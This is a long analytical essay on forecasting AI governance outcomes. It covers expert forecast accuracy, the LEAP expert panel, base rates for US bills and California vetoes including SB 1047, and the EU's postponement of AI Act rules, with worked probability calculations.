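expected squared error = unavoidable uncertainty + bias² + variance

Bias is the error from using a model that is wrong on average, and variance is the error from estimating the model's parameters with limited data. Someone who wants to explain an outcome tries to remove the bias, but predicting it well requires keeping the combined error from bias and variance as small as possible. A simpler model that leaves out a true cause may therefore predict better.

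In the example of the bills, ignoring sponsors adds a squared bias of 0.0017. Using them means estimating two rates of passage instead of one, each from half as many bills. If there are n past bills of each kind, this raises the variance by about 0.06/n. The two increases in error are equal when n is about 36. A forecaster with 20 past bills of each kind would therefore predict better, on average, by giving every bill the same probability, even though sponsors matter. Short records are normal in AI governance, so analysts will often know of real causes whose effects they can't estimate well enough to use.

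### Knowing the right facts and weighing them unevenly

Experts usually combine several facts in their heads, which adds another source of error. In a 1991 chapter subtitled *How Can Experts Know So Much and Predict So Badly?*, Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed evidence of this problem, mainly from fields such as medicine, psychology and finance. Experts in those fields knew which information to look for and had more elaborate rules for using it, but they often predicted little better than novices and usually worse than simple formulas.

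One of the main reasons is that experts may give the same fact much more weight in one case than in the next, without good reason. Researchers can show this by fitting a formula to nothing but an expert's past judgements. The formula tends to predict better than the expert because it applies the same weights every time. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas fitted to those judgements.

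If an expert's probabilities are right on average but vary randomly around the true values, this inconsistency raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the error. Suppose an analyst knows that a bill sponsored by a committee chair has an 18% chance and that other bills have a 10% chance, but the analyst's estimates typically differ from those values by five percentage points. These errors add 0.05² = 0.0025 to the score. That is more than the 0.0017 by which knowing about sponsors reduced it, so a clerk who gave every bill 14% would do better.

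The experts in the Forecasting Project may have had this problem. Martin and colleagues note that their model gave equal weight to every earlier case, while the experts concentrated on a few leading ones, as lawyers learn to do. Leading cases are a good guide to the law but a tiny sample of how the justices vote, and two experts who choose different ones may reach opposite forecasts. But the Project didn't ask anyone to predict the same case twice, so it can't show how inconsistent its experts were.

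### When a forecaster needs an explanation

Explanations can still improve forecasts, because small causes can add up. Suppose ten independent factors each double a bill's odds of passing, each is present in half of all bills, and about half of all bills pass. Someone who knew all ten and weighed them correctly would get a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% on every bill. Few experts know ten independent causes of a legislative outcome, but the example shows that an explanation with little predictive value alone may be worth including in a larger model.

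Explanation is most useful when a client wants to know what would happen if somebody acted. Suppose AI bills that a large developer endorses pass 30% of the time and other bills pass 10% of the time. A journalist who learns of an endorsement can use the 30% figure without knowing why endorsed bills pass more often, as long as the pattern is reliable. But the developer can't use it to decide whether to endorse a bill. If developers mostly endorse bills that are going to pass anyway, another endorsement may change nothing. Forecasts about the effect of an action therefore need a causal explanation, which records of past bills can't replace.

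New institutions are harder to forecast. A regulator that has just gained the power to fine AI developers has no record of fines, so a forecaster has to decide which older regulators it will resemble. That choice depends on an explanation of what drives enforcement, such as the agency's budget or its relations with the government. The resulting forecast may still be inaccurate, because several explanations may seem equally good and there are no past cases to choose between them. Without past cases, forecasters can also most easily mistake a detailed story for evidence.

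Explanations can also show that a base rate no longer applies. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in 1954. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The 2002 experts seem to have noticed some exceptions of this kind. In the eight cases about judicial power, they predicted 95% of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's votes correctly, according to Sherry's figures, while the model got only one of the eight right. Martin and colleagues think these cases depended on details such as the wording of a statute, which only the experts could read.

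The same panel's poor record when it predicted "affirm" suggests that experts also see exceptions where there are none. Knowing the details seems to help when a case really is an exception, but an expert can have a good explanation for why a case is an exception and still be wrong.

*Integrating Explanation and Prediction in Computational Social Science* (Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should test causal explanations by using them to predict outcomes in changed conditions. An expert on AI law who believes the Minnesota judge refused xAI's request because the company delayed could predict, before the next rulings, that judges will refuse 80% of similar requests from companies that waited for months and 50% of those from companies that sued at once. If judges then refuse both groups equally often over a few dozen cases, delay may still explain the Minnesota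 ruling, but it is little help in forecasting other rulings.

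## What have experts forecast about AI governance, and what came of it?

Experts have begun to give probabilities that AI governance events will happen by specific dates, but few of those dates have passed. Some of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), an ongoing survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

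*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists from think tanks and other non-profits. The organisers wanted prominent people whom policymakers would likely consult, so they chose by reputation, much as the Supreme Court Forecasting Project did in 2002. The experts get a new set of questions about once a month and explain their answers in writing. Superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part.

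In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with these experts, though they expected slightly less AI progress.

Individual experts still disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The answer a client gets from one expert therefore depends heavily on which expert they ask, and knowing the expert's profession helps little in predicting it.

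Those first three waves were about AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. Policy staff have no obvious advantage on such subjects. They might have one in forecasting what Congress will do, but those waves didn't test that.

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did include a question about an AI governance event: when would the US, the UK or the EU restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds? According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

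These figures imply a fairly steady risk. If no government has restricted a release by 2028, the forecast leaves a one in three chance that one will do so by 2030, which is about 18% a year. If none has by 2030, there is a one in two chance over the following four years, or about 16% a year. (The medians for different dates may come from different people, so this describes the panel rather than any one expert.)

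Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026 and lets the European Commission restrict a model's availability. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

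On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this export-control directive did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The directive partly supported both groups of forecasters. The US government was willing to cut off access to a leading model, as the early group expected, but it acted after the release, as the late group said governments usually do. Someone who had given a 90% chance to "serious government intervention against an AI model in 2026" would have been right, but the directive did not count toward LEAP's actual question.

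The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch whether government action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models met the criterion. Its report on the tenth wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers a survey about the benefits of AI that began four days after the directive. The report doesn't return to the release question.

### A policy workshop from 2023

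An older set of forecasts, which has had more time to come true, is from a two-day workshop in 2023. The forecasting platform Metaculus held it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. About 20 people took part, including technical and policy experts on AI and Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting records.

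The organisers began with four scenarios for the world in 2030. The experts listed developments that could lead to each one, and the group then looked for US policies and agreements between AI companies that might affect the most important of these. Mixed teams, each with at least one Pro Forecaster, gave probabilities for the resulting questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative.

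Many of the questions asked for conditional forecasts. For example, participants gave a 10% chance that the US would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if no "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 30% if one did. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. Metaculus counted any disaster as a moderate AI catastrophe if it led a senior minister or head of state of one of five major powers to publicly express concern, so people could also disagree about which forecast to score.

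Conditional forecasts do allow a check that needs no outcome. If c is the chance of a catastrophe by 2025, the overall chance of limits by 2025 is

0.30c + 0.10(1 − c) = 0.10 + 0.20c

Participants separately gave a 15% chance of limits by 2027. The chance by 2027 can't be lower than the chance by 2025, so c can't be more than 25%. Even at 25%, the forecasts fit together only if limits had no chance of arriving in the two extra years. Yet participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. These numbers are barely consistent, perhaps because different people answered the two questions or the wording differed.

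Other conditional forecasts were about what policies would achieve. Participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would learn to improve themselves if the government did not restrict how programs can call AI models, and 67% if it did. Metaculus concluded that such a restriction could have a high impact. But a government that imposed one would probably be more alarmed about AI and might be taking other precautions, so the 23-point gap isn't necessarily the effect of the restriction.

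Several of the workshop's forecasts about policy and politics can be compared with events:

| Forecast in 2023 | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered this in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
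| The US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to limit development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes |

The last forecast is hard to judge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. This might count as the joint commitment, but the companies set the limits themselves, so a strict judge could say the pledge didn't constrain them.

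The reporting requirement came within six months of the workshop, so the 15% forecast looks much too low. However, the score for the first three forecasts in the table depends on one detail of the resolution criteria. If the requirement counts as having happened, their average Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. If it had to still be in force at the start of 2026, the answer is "no" because the order was revoked, and the average improves to 0.06.

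The workshop's broadest conclusion was that the US was unlikely to take "meaningful" action on AI before 2027. Metaculus defined "meaningful" as reducing the risk of human extinction by more than a trivial amount. Nobody can check whether the reporting requirement did that. The published medians combine the Pro Forecasters with the experts, so they don't show whether the policy experts forecast better or worse than the others.

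The public forecasting website Metaculus also asked, in *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), whether the US would limit foreign access to some generative AI services before 2026. The 93 forecasters put the chance at 1.9%. The directive against foreign use of Anthropic's models came less than six months after that deadline. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because a government that is very unlikely to act before one date can be quite likely to act soon after it. But a client who remembered the low probability and forgot the deadline would have been badly misled.

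A smaller group was more confident about restrictions on the models themselves. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance of a ban on transfers to some entities and a 10% chance of one covering at least 100 countries. The next month, the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced closed models to much of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. As with the reporting requirement, a forecaster could predict the government's action correctly and still be scored as wrong if the question required the rule to take effect.

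### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Since 2025, one of the main questions in American AI policy has been whether federal law would override state AI laws, which is called federal preemption. Many experts have published views on it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A few months later the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted, without giving a probability, that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional.

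Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. The crowd forecast for a federal AI law in 2025, which ended at 1%, was already at about that level on 11 November, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. However, the question was about laws that regulate AI or authorise its regulation, so a law that only stopped states from regulating AI might not have counted.

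Congress passed no such law that year, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not itself invalidate any state law.

State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* graded the prediction as partly resolved because the executive order had arrived. This was generous, since the prediction was about an order banning state laws. The page acknowledged that the difference between the predicted order and the actual one would matter for the final grade, due in October 2026. It also said that the prediction would be a miss if the task force's lawsuits didn't reach the Supreme Court in time, and that litigation timelines work against twelve-month predictions.

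The prediction also required two events to happen within a year. If the chance of an order was 60% and the chance that the Supreme Court would then strike it down within the year was 5%, the whole prediction had a 3% chance of coming true. Giving half credit for the order rewards the easier half of a very unlikely forecast. If the report had given separate probabilities for the order and the ruling, readers could have learned from both.

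The administration kept trying to override state AI laws in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists its main moves. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a statement arguing that existing federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act.

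Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued throughout that the president and federal agencies had no power to override state laws. EPIC has a side in this dispute, and Butler's argument was about legal authority, not a forecast of what would happen to those laws. The difference mattered in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's AI Act. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law, which the governor signed on 14 May. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

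In late 2025, a company operating in Colorado might have asked a lawyer whether the administration's legal theory was sound. The lawyer could have correctly answered "probably not" and still left the company unprepared for what came next. The company needed a probability that its duties under the Act would change by a certain date, for any reason. Estimating that probability doesn't require knowing whether the lawsuits influenced the legislature.

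Colorado's new law also settled nothing about Bullock's assessment of the leaked draft order, because no court had ruled on the old one.

Congress also returned to the subject with a draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which Roll Call reported on in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, have outside auditors check their systems or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

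Then the Democrats won the November midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The White House wanted nearly the opposite, but a badly worded forecasting question about "federal preemption of state AI laws" would resolve the same way for both.

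At the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and Broadband Breakfast listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling first. The Supreme Court hadn't ruled either, so the second half of the State of AI Report's prediction had failed by its own rules.

Predictions about the next stage are also expressed in words rather than probabilities. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Smith (2026) wrote in December that the midterms "won't end America's AI patchwork" of state laws but "could bring a federal standard". The first claim would be easy to score if it had a date and a probability. Because the second claims only that a standard "could" come, it will be hard to call wrong whatever Congress does.

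### How many forecasts would be enough?

Many other expert predictions about AI governance also can't be scored for accuracy. When the online law journal Just Security asked experts to identify trends to watch in 2026, the lawyer Josh Geltzer wrote about the division of power between the federal government and the states. Naming a trend helps readers decide what to follow, but it doesn't give them a specific prediction to check against what happens.

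The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Its *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that they disagreed about almost everything except that governments are failing to keep up, which is a judgement about the present. The rest of the survey, which the Council's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* plots across four possible worlds, can't be checked for nearly a decade.

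The LEAP paper compares what different groups expect, not how accurate they have been. The policy staff who took part are an identifiable group, so the organisers could eventually score their forecasts separately. To do that, they would need to ask far more questions about AI governance than they have so far, and wait for those questions to resolve.

Suppose a policy expert gives 85% to a series of events, and in truth only 70% of such events happen. That is a serious error for a client, who faces twice the stated risk of being wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, while keeping the risk of wrongly faulting a calibrated expert at about 5%, a researcher needs roughly

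n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70)]² ≈ 52

events. The two square roots measure how much luck affects a single event under each hypothesis, and the bottom line is the gap that the researcher is trying to detect. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of events needed.

Exact calculations give similar results. In each row below, the researcher calls the expert overconfident after a certain number of misses, chosen so that a calibrated expert would rarely have that many:

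| Resolved forecasts of 85% | Misses needed | Chance of wrongly faulting a calibrated expert | Chance of catching the overconfident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5% | 35% |
| 20 | 7 | 2% | 39% |
| 50 | 13 | 3% | 78% |
| 100 | 22 | 4% | 97% |

The 2023 workshop produced too few checkable forecasts to fill even the first row of the table, and they weren't all at the same probability. An expert who gave one 85% forecast a month would need more than four years to make 50.

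Asking more experts about the same event doesn't show whether they are calibrated as a group. If all 339 LEAP experts forecast whether a government will restrict a release, the researcher can compare their 339 probabilities with each other, but has only one outcome to check them against. The survey of American litigators was more informative about calibration because its 481 lawyers forecast their own, mostly unrelated cases.

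The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, and AI bills are not. One election, accident or lobbying campaign can change the prospects of dozens of them at once. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of events:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of events, m is the number in each related group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If 50 bills fall into five groups of ten and the correlation is 0.2, they provide as much information as 18 independent bills. The researcher would need about 140 bills to match 50 independent ones. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody can estimate the correlation well from such a short record.

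Crowd forecasts have a much larger record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A client can't assume that policy experts would do as well, or that the result holds for forecasts about AI laws.

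Scoring forecasts before their deadlines is also risky, because an event forecast to happen "by 2028" can happen early, but nobody can say it failed to happen until 2028. Suppose an expert gives a 25% chance to each of 40 AI laws passing within two years, and ten of them do. After one year, perhaps five have passed and the other 35 are still undecided. Someone who scored only the settled forecasts would see that all five laws had passed and conclude that 25% was far too low. To avoid this, a researcher has to wait for every deadline, including those of events that have already happened. For LEAP's question about restricted releases, the last deadline is in 2034.

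## Which base rates apply to AI bills, vetoes and legal deadlines?

Forecasts about AI governance have a short record, but legislatures and governors have been deciding on bills for much longer. A forecaster can use this history by choosing a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and counting how often the event happened among them. The forecaster then adjusts this base rate for whatever is unusual about the new case. The experts in the 2002 Supreme Court contest would have done better by predicting reversal every time, which is the same as using the base rate without adjustment.

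### Bills in the US Congress

Very few bills introduced in Congress become law. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, which enacted 274 laws, or one for every 70 measures. A bill's chances improve greatly as it advances. When a committee approves a bill, it "reports" it to the full House or Senate. The last two rates below come from the 2024 totals in the Congressional Record's *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026):

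| Starting point | Rough share that became law |
|---|---|
| Every measure introduced in 2023–24 | 1.4% |
| The same, without resolutions that can't become law | 1.7% |
| Bills that a committee reported in 2024 | 25% |
| Bills that passed the chamber where they began in 2024 | 36% |

The 25% figure is 237 laws divided by 951 committee reports. It is approximate because some of those laws had left committee the year before, some skipped committee, and a bill reported in both chambers counts twice. The second row is based on the assumption that resolutions made up about a sixth of measures over the two years, as they did in 2024.

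These rates also leave out bills that pass as part of other bills. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* describes a report that found hundreds of bills from the same Congress included in larger packages. If there were 300, the share of introduced bills that became law would be about 3.6%, twice the figure in the table. This matters for AI because the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 was part of a budget bill.

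The time of year matters too. With two weeks of the 2023–24 Congress left, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* reported 137 laws, exactly half of the final total. The current Congress, which ends in early January, had enacted 149 laws by 23 November 2026, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws*. A forecaster who assumed that laws arrive at a steady monthly rate would underestimate the chances of a bill that is ready for a final vote in December. But a bill introduced in December has almost no time to go through committee.

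Statistical models can make several such adjustments at once. In 2017 John Nay published a machine-learning model that forecast the outcomes of bills introduced from 2001 onwards, trained only on earlier Congresses. The model used each bill's wording and facts such as whether its sponsor was in the majority party. For newly introduced bills, those facts predicted better than the wording did. Percentage accuracy is a poor measure of such a model, because predicting that every bill would fail would have been right more than 98% of the time in 2023–24.

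### A California governor's vetoes

Bills that reach a governor are much more likely to become law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills that reached him from 2019 to 2025, or 14% (Micheli, 2025, *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*). His yearly rate ranged from 8% in 2021 to 16.5% in 2019. The legislature can override a veto with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, but it last did so in 1979 (CalMatters, 2024). A forecaster can therefore treat a veto as final.

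Newsom's veto record won't be much use for forecasting bills passed in 2027, because he leaves office in January, after a last batch of 1,160 bills (CalMatters, *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?*, 2026). Veto rates differ widely between governors. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) gives an average of 17.4% over 42 years, ranging from about 1% under Jerry Brown to 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger. Until the next governor has a record, a forecaster could start near the long-run average and expect to revise it quickly.

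### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to have safeguards against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom had until 30 September to act. People discussing the bill online pointed out that governors veto only about 15% of bills, and asked why traders thought a veto was so much more likely for this one.

The traders were using Manifold, where people bet play money. A copy of the market page *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* saved on 20 September shows a 77% chance of a veto, a 17% chance of a signature and a 6% chance that the bill would become law unsigned. A second Manifold market showed a 75% chance of a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

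Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it takes to move from 15% to 75%:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a veto is coming than if it isn't. A 15% chance means odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and a 75% chance means odds of 3. Dividing 3 by 0.176 gives a likelihood ratio of 17.

A warning sign must be far more common among vetoed bills than among others to raise the probability of a veto from 15% to 75%. Suppose a governor vetoes 150 of 1,000 bills, and the sign appears on 90 of the vetoed bills (60%) and 30 of the other 850 (3.5%). A bill with the sign then has a 90 in 120, or 75%, chance of a veto. This result depends as much on the sign being rare among the other bills as on its being common among the vetoed ones. Industry lobbying alone wouldn't be enough, because companies lobby against many bills that governors sign.

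The opposition to SB 1047 was unusual in other ways. According to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna signed a letter urging Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. All four were California Democrats, like Newsom. The start-up investor Y Combinator lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it. On 17 September, Newsom told a technology conference that he was worried about its chilling effect on the industry. Many people also cited his presidential ambitions. Those applied to every bill on his desk, so they were evidence about this one only because they gave him more reason to listen to national Democrats and wealthy donors.

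There were also reasons to expect Newsom to sign the bill. Both chambers had passed it, polls showed public support, and he was willing to regulate AI. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* counts 17 other AI bills that he signed that session. We can't calculate a veto rate from that count, because Linklaters doesn't say how many other AI bills he vetoed, but it does show that he didn't veto bills just because they were about AI.

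Forecasters can easily overcount this kind of evidence when the signs are related. Suppose opposition from national Democrats is four times as common among bills that are vetoed as among other bills, and so is heavy industry lobbying. If the two signs are independent within each group of bills, they multiply the odds of a veto by 16, which raises a 15% chance to 74%. But they may be related, since Consumer Watchdog notes that nearly half of the top career donors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna came from technology and software. If lobbying multiplies the odds by only 1.5 once a forecaster knows about the politicians' opposition, the combined factor is 6 and the chance of a veto is 51%.

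The evidence clearly justified a large move toward a veto, but settling on 75% was guesswork. LAist lists opposition from powerful interests among Newsom's usual reasons for a veto, and a governor's public criticism of a bill on his desk is a much stronger sign than anything a lobbyist does. However, nobody seems to have counted how often he signed bills that faced similar opposition. Someone could still count them. If he had vetoed 16 of 40 such bills, the base rate would be 40%, and the remaining evidence would need a likelihood ratio of only 4.5 to raise the probability to 75%.

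The veto is weak evidence about whether the traders' forecast of 75% was too high. It was five times as probable under that forecast as under the base rate of 15%, so it is strong evidence against relying on the base rate alone. But it was only one and a half times as probable under 75% as under a forecast of 50%.

Traders also didn't need to foresee Newsom's reasons. He argued in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Several commenters on another Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, doubted that this was his real motive.

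### The EU's postponement of its AI rules

EU laws usually start as a proposal from the European Commission, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' governments, must both approve. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the five years to July 2024, when the institutions adopted 415 laws. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals over the same period, so about 91% of finished proposals became law. This rate makes more sense than the 89% found by dividing the 415 laws by the 468 proposals the Commission made in those years, because some of the laws were proposed before 2019 and about 120 proposals were still open at the end.

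On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal had a good chance of becoming law eventually, but companies needed to know whether it would do so by 2 August 2026, eight and a half months later. Laws that the institutions agree at first reading, the usual route, take 17 months on average, and those that need a second reading take 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

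At least a sixth of the laws passed at first reading probably took no more than eight and a half months, half the 17-month average. The European Parliament used an urgent procedure, mainly for Brexit and the pandemic, that took 1.7 months on average. Without the urgent files, the first-reading average rises from 17 months to 20, which implies that about one file in six was urgent.

A narrower class, recent EU proposals to postpone duties that companies said they weren't ready for, would have made quick adoption look more likely. In late 2024 the EU delayed its deforestation law less than three months after the Commission proposed doing so, and days before the law was due to apply. In early 2025 it delayed some sustainability reporting duties in about seven weeks. But these proposals did little except change dates. The AI package also changed the substance of the rules, which gave negotiators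 more to argue about.

Breaking the process into stages helps a forecaster see where the risk lies. The postponement needed a deal between negotiators, a vote in Parliament, the Council's approval, and publication in the EU's official journal at least three days before the deadline. The chance of all four is

P(deal in time) × P(Parliament approves, given a deal) × P(Council approves, given both) × P(publication in time, given all three)

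Multiplying illustrative stage probabilities of 70%, 97%, 97% and 98% gives about 65%. Most of the risk is in the first stage, and past deals support that. Of roughly 300 files negotiated between the institutions, the European Parliament's report names six (about 2%) whose provisional deals ran into trouble in the Council. Five of the six eventually became law.

Even a temporary delay could have made the AI package miss its deadline. Negotiators reached deals on platform workers and on companies' supply chains in December 2023, but not enough governments supported them until March 2024. The deal on the AI package was reached on 7 May 2026, so a three-month delay would have lasted until 7 August, five days too late.

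The estimate should rise as the proposal passes each stage and fall while it waits. Suppose that the 70% for a deal in time consists of a 40% chance of a deal by the end of April and a 30% chance of a later one that is still in time. When talks ended without agreement on 28 April, the first possibility was almost gone. That left the 30% chance of a later deal against the 30% chance of no deal in time, so the chance of a deal fell to 50%. The forecast would then have moved as follows:

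| Date | Event | Chance of postponement by 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission makes its proposal | 65% |
| 28 April 2026 | Talks end without agreement | 46% |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | 92% |
| Mid-June | Parliament approves it | 95% |
| 29 June | Council approves it | 98% |
| 27 July | The new law enters into force | 100% |

These figures were set in hindsight, so they show how the calculation works rather than what a good forecaster would have said. The pattern is still realistic, because the deal in May settled most of the uncertainty. White & Case wrote soon afterwards in *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) that formal adoption was "expected before 2 August". The Council's approval on 29 June, reported in Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added only a few percentage points to the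 probability. The Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The whole process took just over eight months, about half the average for a first-reading law. The new law took 81 days from provisional deal to entry into force, so at that pace a deal reached a week later would have missed the deadline. The institutions might have moved faster after a later deal, but a forecaster in April couldn't have counted on it.

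Multiplying stages can also produce forecasts that are much too low. Someone who gives each of ten steps a 90% chance ends up at 35%, which is correct only if each 90% assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A proposal that has passed several stages usually has majority support, so the later steps should get probabilities much closer to 100%. The chain also covers only one route. The institutions could have split the new dates from the rest of the package and passed them alone, and a complete estimate would have added the chance of that.

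### Is the choice of class arbitrary?

The novelty of AI is often overstated as an objection to using base rates, because governors, committees and courts are established institutions that often treat AI like any other subject. In the Minnesota case, for example, xAI's delay in suing could have defeated a challenge to any state law. The other main objection is that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing a different reference class.

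The second half is harder to answer. A forecaster in November 2025 could have put the EU's postponement into at least four classes:

| Reference class | Typical time to pass | Suggests the deadline would be met? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws agreed at first reading | 17 months | No |
| Laws under the urgent procedure | 1.7 months | Yes |
| The AI Act itself | 37 months | No |
| Two recent postponements of other laws | Under 3 months | Yes |

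The AI Act is the only one of these classes specifically about AI, but it would have been the most misleading. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the date on which Schoenegger's (2021) Metaculus question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, resolved. The type of decision mattered more than whether it concerned AI, because a long, contested law that creates new duties is a poor guide to a short one that postpones them.

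A common reply to the objection is to use several classes and report the spread. For SB 1047, this would have looked like a careful answer and still been badly wrong:

| Reference class | Veto rate | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Bills sent to Newsom in 2021, his lowest year | 8% | 35 |
| All bills sent to Newsom, 2019–2023 | 14% | 19 |
| All governors over 42 years | 17% | 14 |
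| The highest rate under any governor | 35% | 6 |

A forecaster who reported a range of 8% to 35% would have missed the traders' estimate by a wide margin. The four classes differ in how often governors vetoed bills, but they all consist mostly of routine bills that few people outside Sacramento noticed. More classes of that kind would have made the range look better supported without fixing the problem. The spread measures uncertainty only if at least one class shares the feature that makes the case unusual, which here was opposition from powerful people in the governor's own party.

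Narrow classes contain few cases, which makes their base rates less reliable. Newsom's rate for 2019 to 2023 rests on 4,518 bills, so chance could have moved it by only about half a percentage point. A 30% rate based on 20 fiercely contested bills would typically be off by ten points. With only two earlier attempts at postponement, both successful, the base rate is 100%, but two cases can't justify certainty. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 3 out of 4, or 75%. Even that may be too high, since people are more likely to remember postponements that passed than ones that failed with little notice.

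For the EU's postponement, the classes disagreed so strongly that averaging them would have hidden the main question of whether the institutions would treat the proposal as an emergency or as ordinary business. Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance of meeting the deadline in the first case and 15% in the second, and thought the two cases equally likely. The overall forecast would be 52.5%. If Parliament then put the file on a fast timetable, and this made the forecaster 80% sure of emergency treatment, the forecast would rise to 75%.

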